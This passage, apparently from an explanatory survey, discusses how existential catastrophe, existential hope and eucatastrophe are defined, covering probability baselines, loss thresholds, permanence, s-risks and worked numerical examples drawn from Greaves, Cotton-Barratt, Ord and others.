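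She doesn't think that conditioning would lead us to waste resources, because we can't make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news less likely. In the example, a completely reliable investigation has a 10% chance of reducing expected value to zero and a 90% chance of raising it to 100. The average is 90, the same as before the investigation. Refusing to investigate doesn't preserve any expected value on average, and it gives up the chance to act on what we would have learned.

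The takeover is a harder case than the discovery. Suppose that before it happens, people have good evidence that any such regime would have only a 10% chance of proving permanent. Expected value then falls from 100 to 90 if we describe the event as a dictatorship taking over, which is far too small a loss to count as an existential catastrophe, but it falls to zero if we describe the event as a permanent dictatorship taking over. Both descriptions are true of the same takeover. We can say that the catastrophe happened on the day the regime seized power only if we treat its permanence as part of the event, even though nobody outside the inner circle could have known about it.

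Events that we already know about also raise a problem. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since. By 2023, people's probabilities already reflect the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and relative to 2023 it isn't an existential catastrophe. The natural reply is to use the evidence people had before it happened. Greaves also compares this to the problem of old evidence in the philosophy of science. A fact that scientists already knew can support a theory, although learning it again would not change their probabilities. She expects that whatever solves that problem will solve this one.

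### Objective chances

As an alternative to evidential probabilities, Greaves offers objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows. An existential catastrophe then happens between two dates if the expected value of the future, calculated from the chances at each date, falls by a large enough fraction of the loss that extinction would have caused. In the secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops when the regime acquires its technology, and the later discovery does not change it. Nobody has to decide how much to include in the description of the takeover. Old catastrophes cause no difficulty either, because the chances in 2010 do not change when people learn more about them.

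These chances can't come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a chance of 1, and no event could lower the expected value of the future. But we ordinarily say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and we can still say so if physics turns out to be deterministic. Greaves suggests that our best theories of politics might similarly make sense of President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

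Defining existential catastrophe in terms of chances is difficult because different theories can assign different chances to the same outcome. A theory of mass politics might give an uprising a 30% chance of success, while a psychological theory detailed enough to predict what each guard will do might give it 1%. We would have to choose one theory, or say that an event is an existential catastrophe only relative to a level of description. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, though she thinks that people who worry more about old catastrophes could reasonably prefer chances.

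As a middle option, the online reply on behalf of Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposes using the probabilities of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. If the observer knows about the regime's technology, the takeover counts as a catastrophe and the discovery doesn't. But deciding how much the observer knows seems no easier than choosing a theory.

### Extinction as the measuring rod

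Greaves's formula counts extinction as an existential catastrophe and compares other events with it. A future with survivors also counts if it loses at least nine-tenths as much expected value as extinction would, or half as much under the lower threshold. A smaller lasting loss is a trajectory change. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government whose authoritarian controls permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, which would not be an existential catastrophe under either threshold.

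Some trajectories would be worse than extinction. Suppose the future we now expect is 100 units better than extinction, and a regime that tortures its subjects indefinitely would be 50 units worse than extinction. The regime's takeover would lose 150 units of value, one and a half times as much as extinction. On this definition, ending the future and making it worse differ only in how much value we lose, and extinction need not be the greatest loss.

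The classification also depends on how good a future we expect now. A comfortable world with permanently frozen technology might be 8 units better than extinction. For an optimist who expects a future 100 units better than extinction, entering that world would lose 92% as much value as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe. For a pessimist who expects a future only 10 units better than extinction, it would lose 20% as much and is a trajectory change. The two may agree completely about what life in the frozen world would be like. Carlsmith notes this as a drawback of defining existential catastrophe through expected value, since classifying an event then requires premises about the future's current expected value.

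### When the rod fails

Greaves's benchmark picks out very bad events only if early extinction would itself be very bad. Suppose someone thinks humanity's future will contain so much suffering that extinction would be better by 50. Extinction then has a loss of −50. With a threshold of 90%, the loss required to count as an existential catastrophe is 90% of −50, or −45. An event that makes no difference has a loss of zero, which is greater than −45, so every trivial event counts. The loss from immediate painless extinction is below −45, so it is one of the few events that do not count.

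In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar formula for AI systems, with the same limitation. They measure an AI agent's harm as a fraction of the drop in value from the world without the agent to a world unrelated to human preferences. They note that this is meaningful only if the world without the agent is better.

People's values can lead them to reject the assumption that extinction is very bad. If we give strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, we are less likely to conclude that extinction would be bad. On a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction might be little greater than the loss to people alive today. The right side of the formula would then be positive but small, and the loss from a disaster that affected only the present generation could exceed it. Greaves says only that it is less clear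 what person-affecting views imply about extinction.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so whether preventing extinction is good depends partly on the welfare of people whose lives we cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, compare future generations with this background population. Preventing extinction is good if future people would be better off on average than the background population, because their existence would raise the overall average, and bad if they would be worse off.

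Whether extinction counts as a catastrophe also depends on facts and forecasts, even for someone who only wants the greatest total welfare. Some people who hold that view think humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement. Akova imagines people in an ecological collapse who agree that their future will be grim and choose a painless death together. Akova argues that if they are right about the future, their extinction is no longer an evil to prevent. But measuring catastrophe by lost expected value does not require wanting the greatest total welfare, since some philosophers hold that extinction would be enormously bad for reasons other than the welfare it would prevent.

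The definition can also fail after a catastrophe. In Example B, a lasting dictatorship was worth 0, the same as extinction. Suppose instead that life under it is bad enough to make it worth −10. With a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 100, expected value after the takeover is about −9, so extinction would be an improvement. Losing the chance of escape would make things worse still, but it wouldn't count as losing a large fraction of expected value, because no positive expected value remains. The definition therefore allows a second catastrophe only if the first leaves a future with positive expected value.

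Greaves leaves open what benchmark to use instead, because the answer probably depends on why someone thinks extinction would not be so bad. If the reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests setting the benchmark by the value of human lives alone. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might replace extinction in the formula with a permanent world tyranny. The calculation would work as before, but extinction would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, and only futures in which somebody survives and suffers would.

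## Eucatastrophe and existential hope

The expected value of the future can rise sharply, for example when people overthrow a regime that seemed almost certain to last forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term existential eucatastrophe for an event that makes expected value much higher than it was before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the happy endings of fairy tales, adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" in its classical sense of a sudden turn. In *On Fairy Stories*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1939, he describes this turn as a miraculous grace, "never to be counted on to recur", and calls the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history. Flieger explains in a guide to the essay, also titled *On Fairy Stories*, that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was a believable prospect.

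The technical concept of eucatastrophe keeps the element of surprise, because a good event that was almost certain to happen adds little to expected value. But the concept doesn't require a threat of disaster, or anyone to feel relieved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example from the past is the origin of life, which nobody witnessed. They also include multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. If intelligence was bound to follow once life began, its value was already part of the expected value from that point on.

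More generally, they count it as an existential eucatastrophe to pass any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for an unlikely step required for an advanced civilisation to exist. Suppose that a lifeless planet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing life, and that its future is worth 100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The expected value is 0.1 before life appears and 100 afterwards. If a second, equally difficult filter remains, the origin of life raises expected value only from 0.0001 to 0.1. That is also a thousandfold increase, so it counts as a eucatastrophe even though the planet's prospects are still poor.

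For Greaves, a eucatastrophe must increase the expected value of humanity's future by an amount "comparable to or greater than" its existing expected value, though she also mentions requiring an increase of many times that value. Her candidates include the industrial revolution in the past, and space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI in the future. Because she compares the gain with what we already expect, small improvements can qualify when the outlook is terrible. If people living under a dictatorship have a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 100, and their future is otherwise worth 0, its expected value is 1. A split in the ruling party that raised the chance of escape to 3% would triple that value and count as a eucatastrophe, even though the regime would probably still last.

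### Events and non-events

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that we should seek existential eucatastrophes as well as avoid existential catastrophes. They admit that this lesson isn't new in some ways, because Bostrom's definition, as they read it, already counts a missed eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it can never rise, so that definition has no separate category for gains. Someone who helps humanity reach a wonderful future would count as preventing the catastrophe of missing it.

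They reply that describing a planet's lifeless history as a catastrophe seems odd to them because we think more naturally in terms of events than non-events. Without the word "event", the expected-value definition would not exclude this case. In the example of the great filter, a planet that stays lifeless until its star dies loses its whole expected value of 0.1, which is as large a fraction as extinction would destroy. But the chance of life declines over billions of years, so the loss doesn't occur on any particular day.

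Greaves likewise suggests that only fairly specific happenings should count as events. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would count, but humanity never settling another planet would not, so settlement could be a eucatastrophe without its absence being a catastrophe. She adds that an event could still be a catastrophe if it made settlement much less likely. Slow losses raise a similar difficulty because they may involve no single event.

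This distinction is useful for naming things, but it is no reason to care less about a missed opportunity. It can also depend on whether there happens to be a deadline. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter imagined receiving a message from an alien spacecraft that passed us a few thousand years ago. If we signal within ten years, it might turn back. After that it will be out of range. Staying silent is a non-event, but the craft passes out of range at a specific time, and much of the future's expected value could be lost when it does.

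The commenter asked whether we should call back the aliens, who might destroy the Earth or raise us to their level of civilisation. Suppose silence leaves us with an expected value of 40, while calling them gives an even chance of 0 or 100. Calling raises expected value to 50 but also introduces a 50% chance of extinction, so it increases both existential risk and existential hope. Someone who maximises expected value would call, while someone who aimed only to reduce existential risk would probably stay silent.

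### When risk reduction and hope are the same work

A single project often both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Greaves shows this with a simple model of a good turn of events, S. Without S, the future is much worse than with it, but much better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 with S, 20 without it, and 0 if there is extinction. The percentages in brackets show each change relative to the current expected value.

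| Chance of S | Expected value now | S would add | Its absence would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 76 (317%) | 4 (17%) |
| 50% | 60 | 40 (67%) | 40 (67%) |
| 95% | 96 | 4 (4%) | 76 (79%) |

Suppose a gain or loss qualifies if it is at least half the current expected value. When the chance of S is 50%, S is a eucatastrophe and its absence is a catastrophe, so making S more likely both raises hope and lowers risk. At 95%, S would add almost nothing to what we already expect, so only its absence qualifies, as a catastrophe. At 5%, we already expect to go without S, so only S itself qualifies, as a eucatastrophe.

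The threshold matters here too. If a catastrophe had to destroy 90% of expected value, the absence of S would never qualify in this example, because a future worth 20 retains at least a fifth of the expected value.

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore give the same work different names. Suppose both are negotiating a treaty to let humanity settle space peacefully, and they agree on all three values in the model. The optimist, who thinks peaceful settlement is 95% likely, calls the work existential risk reduction. The pessimist, who thinks it is 5% likely, calls it increasing existential hope, but would switch to the optimist's term if the negotiations went well enough to make them an optimist too. Whichever name they use, a treaty that makes S one percentage point more likely adds 0.8 to expected value, because it replaces a 1% chance of a future worth 20 with a 1% chance of one worth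 100.

People could still have good reasons to disagree about whether to work on the treaty, because raising the chance of S from 5% to 6% might be easier or harder than raising it from 95% to 96%. They can't settle which is true by choosing one label over the other.

Losing the chance of S can be a catastrophe even if S was unlikely. If S were worth 10,000 and had a 5% chance, expected value would be 519. Losing that chance would leave 20, a loss of 96%, which is enough to qualify. The pessimist in the treaty example sees only a eucatastrophe because S there is worth just five times as much as its absence. Another commenter in the online discussion doubted that losing a small chance of something enormously valuable should count as a catastrophe. A reply pointed out that Bostrom seems to have this situation in mind, since a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for most of the future's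 expected value.

A different commenter thought there might be no eucatastrophes left to seek. If humanity will reach technological maturity and spread through space unless something wipes it out, then survival already brings most of the value, and it is hard to see what else we could add. In the model, this means S is almost certain if we survive. The commenter also worried that people would compete to create their own preferred eucatastrophes instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Someone replied that focusing on risks may draw too much attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when we might do better to aim for "a positive intermediate state".

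### Does preparation belong to hope?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people were already following both strategies. Some try to identify and avert specific threats, which reduces existential risk. Others try to steer us towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever obstacles come, which they describe as increasing existential hope. When they announced the report, they gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, as an example of the first approach and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example of the second. They added that trying to build safe AI would also increase existential hope.

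Greaves finds the connection between preparation and eucatastrophe "obscure". Preparation could help us seize great opportunities or survive great dangers. If those dangers are further existential catastrophes, preparing for them is a general, indirect way of reducing existential risk.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord could reply that, under their definition, the source of a gain in expected value doesn't matter. Suppose a surviving future is worth 100, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it becomes well prepared but only a 30% chance otherwise. If the chance of becoming well prepared is 10%, expected value is now 36. Becoming well prepared would raise it to 90, enough to count as a eucatastrophe, yet the whole gain comes from a lower chance of extinction. The reply supports the claim that preparation increases existential hope, but Greaves is still right that this doesn't distinguish preparation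 from risk reduction.

Greaves leaves open how much we can do to bring about eucatastrophes. Even if one would be extraordinarily valuable, we would need to find a plausible candidate and a way of making it more likely at a reasonable cost.

### "Existential hope" as an outlook

Since 2015, the phrase "existential hope" has spread more widely than the definition. Organisations that used it in 2025 and 2026 mostly meant a hopeful outlook, or work that encourages one. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote beneficial technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The programme's newsletter, *What if the future could actually be good?*, defines existential hope as the belief that we can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives, and adds that great outcomes are possible but not guaranteed.

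Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential hope as a probability, so a society could feel hopeful while its chance of a eucatastrophe was close to zero. The programme seems to rely on hopeful people being more likely to bring about good outcomes, which would connect the feeling to the probability. Moore (2018) quotes its founder, Allison Duettmann, calling for "intelligent optimism" and tools that lead to action. Foresight Institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* describes the original website as a way to imagine what people could do if they acted from existential hope rather than "existential angst".

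Some uses of "existential hope" are closer to its technical meaning. In the 2018 blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, explains the term as the chance that things turn out much better than expected. *Existential Hope Day*, the announcement of a 2023 Foresight event where Ord spoke, raises the question of how to increase the chance of a really good outcome, "rather than just survival". Neither specifies how large an improvement has to be, but both refer to a chance that we might increase.

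The programme mainly produces visions of good futures and supports people who might help build them. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* lists a podcast and a fellowship for seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs each year. ELTE, announcing a free course on imagining hopeful futures with AI, says it aims to broaden the range of people who engage with AI's long-term direction. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute*, a July 2026 grant notice, reports that the funder recommended $485,000 to expand the programme and create "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology.

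*Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two scenarios for 2035. In one, people rely on powerful AI tools that have limited ability to act on their own. In the other, progress is decentralised, democratic and focused on defence. The programme worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones on the way to each. Forecasts of these milestones could help someone estimate existential hope, but that person would also need to estimate how much each scenario would add to the future's expected value. The second scenario's emphasis on defence also raises Greaves's question again, since better defences could be valuable mainly because they prevent catastrophes.

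*Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the value of developing positive visions, lists several objections to this kind of work. The best future a civilisation can be expected to achieve may not be very good, or reducing existential risk may be our only practical way to make a large and lasting difference. The work might also speed up AI development without enough attention to safety, and utopian projects have a bad record. In Greaves's model, starting from an even chance of S, work that made S two percentage points more likely would add 1.6 to expected value. If it also created a new 3% risk of extinction, falling equally on futures with and without S, that risk would reduce expected value by about 1.8, so the work would do more harm than good.

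SJ Beard, a philosopher who spent a decade at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses the phrase in yet another sense. In announcing a talk by Beard, CSER describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity could foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it. CSER presents this hope of avoiding catastrophe as another way to think about "the same problems". Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, reports that in *Existential Hope*, published that year, Beard treats hope as a product of courage, curiosity and compassion rather than as optimism, and is critical of heroic action and the pursuit of utopia. Beard expects hope to grow through long cooperation across generations, whereas Tolkien's eucatastrophe was a sudden turn that nobody could count on.

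## How large and how lasting a loss must be

An existential catastrophe has to destroy most of the future's value, and many definitions add that the loss must be permanent. This leaves open how much counts as "most", what baseline to measure the loss against and how long the loss must last. The invented example below has six possible futures.

| Future | Probability | Value (best possible = 100) | Share of expected value lost |
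|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 2% | 0 | 100% |
| AI takeover, no humans left | 8% | 1 | 98% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 10% | 5 | 88% |
| Mediocre survival | 40% | 30 | 25% |
| Good | 30% | 60 | None |
| Near-best | 10% | 95 | None |

The expected value is about 40. To apply the definitions, we suppose for each future that an event makes it certain, and compare that future's value with the 40 expected beforehand. Existential risk is then the total probability of the futures that count as catastrophes. Because total extinction is worth 0 here, these percentages agree with Greaves's formula, which uses extinction as its benchmark.

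| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Futures that count | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction only | Total extinction | 2% |
| Human extinction | The above and AI takeover | 10% |
| Losing over 90% of expected value | Total extinction and AI takeover | 10% |
| Losing over half of expected value | The above and dictatorship | 20% |
| Losing over 90% of the best possible value | Total extinction, AI takeover and dictatorship | 20% |
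| Losing over half of the best possible value | The above and mediocre survival | 60% |

The same forecast gives an existential risk of between 2% and 60%, depending on the definition. Counting human extinction, rather than only total extinction, adds the AI takeover and raises the figure from 2% to 10%. Counting losses of over 90% of expected value also gives 10%, but under that definition the AI takeover is included because the resulting world is almost worthless. If the AI civilisation were worth 30, the risk of human extinction would still be 10%, while the risk of losing over 90% of expected value would be only 2%.

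Lowering the threshold from a loss of 90% of expected value to a loss of half adds the dictatorship and doubles the risk to 20%. If we keep the threshold at half but measure the loss against the best possible value, the risk triples to 60%, because mediocre survival, the most likely of the six futures, now also counts. It falls 70% short of the best possible value but only a quarter short of expected value.

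The same good news can also lower the risk measured against one baseline and raise it against the other. Suppose we discover that mediocre survival is 20 percentage points less likely than we thought, and a near-best future 20 points more likely. Expected value rises to 53. The risk of losing over half of the best possible value falls from 60% to 40%. But the risk of losing over 90% of expected value rises from 10% to 20%, because expected value is now high enough that the dictatorship would mean losing 91% of it. No bad future has become more likely, so someone who tracked existential risk by the expected-value definition could mistake a better outlook for a growing danger.

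Published definitions don't always settle which row applies. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, leaves the thresholds vague but says that "very little remains" of our potential after an existential catastrophe, which suggests a threshold nearer to 90% than to 50%. Forethought's *better futures* describes an existential catastrophe as a "near-total loss of value" this century and calls the probability of avoiding one "Surviving". With all six futures settled this century, Surviving would be 80% if the dictatorship counted as a near-total loss and 90% if it didn't.

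In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on a much broader category, "grand challenges", where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the example, 0.1% of expected value is 0.04. A decision that moved a tenth of a percentage point of probability from mediocre survival to the near-best future would add 0.065, so it would qualify.

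### Futures that are very good but far from the best

*“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) describes an outcome similar to mediocre survival. In a disappointing future, humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. In Dickens's most familiar example, the population settles at around ten billion, poverty ends, people become somewhat happier, wild animals keep suffering and nobody settles another planet.

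Dickens considers it debatable whether a disappointing future is an existential catastrophe, but treats the two separately because people who work on existential risk nearly always focus on near-term disasters, and preventing disappointing futures might take different work. In a survey Dickens ran in a Facebook group for effective altruists, the 12 respondents gave disappointing futures a mean probability of 39%, and their answers implied a 42% chance of existential catastrophe. Counting disappointing futures as catastrophes would raise the second figure to 81%. The sample is tiny, and answers to every question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more.

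Dickens also gives an example in which extinction, staying on Earth forever and populating the galaxy each have a one in three chance, and populating the galaxy is worth a trillion times as much as staying on Earth. Dickens calculates that cutting the chance of staying on Earth by one in a billion would do more good than eliminating extinction risk. But this comparison depends mostly on what survivors would go on to do, and the calculation assumes that they would always stay on Earth. If they populated the galaxy in half of the futures saved from extinction, eliminating extinction risk would do about half as much good as eliminating the risk of staying on Earth.

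One commenter on Dickens's essay described a future in which beings who flourish beyond anything we can imagine fill the universe for billions of years, yet produce less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. The commenter didn't want to say that an existential catastrophe had happened in such a future "before all the good stuff happened". Someone replied that anyone who feels this way may have a reason to reject maximising expected total welfare. If total welfare is the measure, the gap in value between this future and the best one could be far larger than the gap between extinction and this future, and "existential catastrophe" is supposed to capture the stakes.

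The choice of baseline affects this case too. Suppose the astronomically good future is worth 1 and the best possible future is worth 1,000. Permanently entering the first is a loss of 99.9% relative to the best possible future. The loss relative to expected value depends on how likely the best future was. If it had a 1% chance, and the astronomically good future was otherwise certain, expected value was about 11 and the loss is 91%. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance, expected value was about 1.1 and the loss is only 9%. The commenter's view is easier to defend in the second case, where hardly anyone had reason to expect more.

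We can test our intuitions about the threshold with gambles. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Their common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If we rank gambles by expected value, this implies that the utopia is worth more than 0.1% of the best possible future. This is a weak lower bound, because a utopia worth only 1% of the best possible future would also meet it.

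Someone who calls the utopia a loss of over 90% of the best possible value would have to prefer a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction to the utopia itself, and someone who calls it a loss of over half would have to prefer a coin flip between the same two outcomes. Many people who would describe the utopia as "far below our potential" would probably refuse both gambles. They could reject expected value as a guide to such choices, but then they would need another way to measure the shortfall.

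People also disagree about what the best future contains. Another commenter suspected that a universe designed around one idea of flourishing would achieve far less than 1% of the possible value according to most other ideas. If so, the chance of an "existential win" might be below 1%, even if a win requires only 1% of the best possible value by one person's values. The commenter recognised that this conclusion was unusual and wondered what the argument was missing. Someone suggested dividing the universe between the different views. With five views and equal shares, the people holding each view could get about a fifth of what they wanted. Everyone would then have lost 80% of the best possible value by their own standards, which is a catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half, but not if it is 90%.

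### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Bostrom's 2002 paper distinguishes endurable risks, where the victims can recover or learn to cope, from terminal ones, which kill or irreversibly cripple them. For one person, a life sentence in prison would count as terminal. Definitions based on expected value don't require a loss to be terminal, and Greaves describes a case in which this difference matters.

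In a hypothetical case, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than we expect to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the expected value of the future falls by as much as it would if humanity went extinct, so this is an existential catastrophe on any definition that considers only the size of the loss.

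This loss is permanent in one sense, because nothing later can undo the torture, and history as a whole will always be worse for it. But anyone alive in 2200 can look forward to as good a future as if the sadist had never lived. Greaves prefers a definition that requires a permanent loss. To exclude the sadist, "permanent" has to mean that the value still to come remains much lower, at every later date, than it would otherwise have been.

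She excludes the case because it is unrealistic. The disasters that worry people in practice would make the whole future worse, and a narrower definition directs attention to those. She accepts that narrowing the definition makes it less simple and less widely applicable. Her reason concerns where to look for danger, and it doesn't make the sadist's act any less bad. The case might also be less far-fetched for minds that run on computers. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) retells a television story in which an uploaded woman endures months of solitary confinement while the man in charge of her waits a few seconds. If someone could run enormous numbers of minds at that speed, a brief episode could contain a vast amount of suffering, and a definition that required permanence would leave it out.

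Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects to dividing states into recoverable and unrecoverable ones, because recovery is a matter of probability. Almost any setback makes humanity slightly less likely to eventually settle other star systems. On the model Arepo has in mind, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly increased the risk of premature extinction. At the other extreme, it is hard to imagine a realistic dictatorship or resource shortage so hopeless that someone maximising expected value would give up on the far future.

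"Recovery" is also ambiguous. Arepo finds that writers use it to mean regaining industry, regaining today's technology, or regaining a space programme that could lead to settling other planets. The survivors of a nuclear war might be likely to regain industry but unlikely to regain such a space programme.

The expected-value definition can answer much of this objection. Suppose a collapse leaves survivors with some chance of regaining a future worth 40, and otherwise nothing. If the chance is 60%, expected value falls from 40 to 24, a loss of 40%. If it is 30%, the loss is 70%, and if it is 5%, the loss is 95%. We don't have to decide which of these collapses is "unrecoverable", only how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe, although Arepo thinks this threshold is ambiguous too.

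The timescale also makes literal permanence less important than it sounds. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each century would last 10,000 years on average. That is longer than recorded history but only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. Humanity would have lost hardly any of its future if a free civilisation then resumed with its prospects intact, but nearly all of it if the regime's fall led to extinction.

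Ord thinks that dystopias must eventually end, and that afterwards we would be more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil our potential. Arepo concludes that most of the harm from these "permanent" states comes from premature extinction, so we could classify them as that. Arepo acknowledges that this doesn't work for a tyranny that rules the universe until its heat death, and would treat that case as a question about the quality of the future, separate from how long it lasts.

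### Slow losses

Michael Aird argues in Convergence Analysis' post on definitions that an existential catastrophe could be slow, although people usually picture a sudden event, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change over the next hundred years includes cases where we pass the point of no return within that time but the worst effects come later. The catastrophe happens when the outcome becomes unavoidable, even if most people don't notice.

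Some existential catastrophes might never look like disasters. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) uses a loose definition of a global catastrophe, on which 10,000 deaths are too few to qualify and 10 million are enough. A desired dystopia, whose inhabitants approve of it, could come about without any rise in deaths or economic damage, and would then be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

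Aird calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but these can add up. Suppose that over several centuries, fifty political decisions each permanently remove 5% of the remaining expected value. No single decision comes close to either of Greaves's thresholds, but together they destroy 92% of the original expected value. Someone who assessed each decision separately would classify all fifty as non-existential.

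Under the version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances, this is an existential catastrophe if we compare the first year with the last, but it may not be if we compare each decade with the next. To apply her other definitions, we would have to treat the whole process as one event. Either way, we have to decide what period to look at.

Disappointing futures are harder to date because the loss doesn't happen on any particular day. Dickens therefore argues that it makes little sense to include them in an estimate of existential risk for the next century.

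### Outcomes worse than extinction

Both tables stop at zero, but some futures could be worse than extinction. Bostrom classifies risks by their scope, from one person to almost all future generations, and by their severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Existential risks are at least crushing and affect at least almost all future generations, so extinction and a future full of torture both qualify.

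Daniel extends both scales. Being tortured for the rest of your life is arguably worse than dying in a car crash, and a disaster could affect sentient beings throughout the universe as well as humanity's descendants. Daniel calls risks of suffering on this scale "s-risks" and introduces them as a subclass of existential risk.

A rule that considers only the risk of losing over half of expected value can miss differences in how bad the outcomes are. Suppose that one of the dictatorship's ten percentage points belongs instead to a regime of mass torture worth −200. The risk of losing over half of expected value is still 20%, but expected value falls from 40 to 38. Adding five percentage points of total extinction, taken from all six futures in proportion to their probabilities, would cause the same drop.

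Preventing extinction and reducing s-risks can also call for different work. Daniel gives the toy example of ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would keep any suffering the AI causes from lasting millions of years. Disaster shelters help people survive but do little to improve the world they survive into. The main reason to group the two together is that some AI safety work reduces both risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes them less important on some views.

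Researchers disagree about how far below zero the scale should go. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that there is a limit to how good the future can be, but not to how bad it can be. A wonderful society doesn't seem to become ten times better if it grows ten times larger, but a hell ten times larger could plausibly be ten times worse.

Suppose goodness has an upper limit but badness does not, and one thriving solar system is already close to that limit. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so a hell that used all of them could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> of such a hell would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the view that only goodness has a limit. Someone who thinks good and bad both grow with the number of beings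 can avoid the conclusion.

Not every s-risk is an existential risk. Daniel imagines a universe that is one-quarter suffering and three-quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential. But Aird notes that almost anything short of abolishing suffering might count as an existential catastrophe on a sufficiently suffering-focused view.

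People who work on s-risks have also had trouble setting a threshold. They originally defined an s-risk as one that could cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. In a comment on Aird's post, a former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk explained that this seemed to include a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally had headaches, and that readers found this off-putting. The later definition requires an amount of suffering that is significant relative to the suffering we expect in the future. This relative threshold solves the headache problem, but it makes the classification depend on a forecast, as with lost expected value.

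### Can a vague line still be useful?

Greaves thinks a vague threshold is desirable because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Many useful words have no exact boundary. Hikers can talk about mountains without agreeing on a minimum height, and people can agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe without agreeing on whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise expect the definitions they discuss to agree much of the time.

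Arepo, by contrast, would reserve categories for differences in kind, such as that between plants and animals, and not use them for differences of degree, such as that between mountains and hills. On this view, we could just state the amount of a quantity like expected value. Hikers don't need a minimum height to define a mountain, but someone counting a country's mountains does, and estimating existential risk is more like counting.

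In the six-futures example, the vagueness of the threshold matters little. If we measure losses against expected value, any threshold from 26% to 87% gives an existential risk of 20%. If we measure them against the best possible value, any threshold from 70% to 94% gives the same figure. The figure stays the same because no future's loss falls inside either range. With more futures spread evenly between worthless and excellent, every change in the threshold would change the figure.

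"Lost most of its value" is ambiguous about the baseline, since it can mean most of what we expected or most of what was possible. Someone who hears that existential risk is 20% or 60% can't tell which is meant. Tolerating borderline cases doesn't help, because the phrase has two separate meanings, as "bank" does. The book chapter *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, which can then affect which risks people prioritise. In the example, a threshold of half leaves the baseline unstated, yet the baseline determines whether mediocre survival, with its 40% probability, is a catastrophe or an ordinary disappointment.

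## Whose extinction counts, and the case of AI takeover

We need a threshold and a baseline to decide whether mediocre survival is an existential catastrophe. Extinction seems simpler to judge, because a group has either died out or it hasn't, but we still have to choose the group. The choice matters most for AI takeover, since AI systems might kill every human and then run their own civilisation for billions of years.

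### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves begins with the extinction of the human species, which she thinks would plausibly be a much greater loss than the extinction of any other species now on Earth, for two reasons. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, which she describes as a high degree of sentience. They are also intelligent enough to have developed technology that supports billions of people and might one day let them settle other planets.

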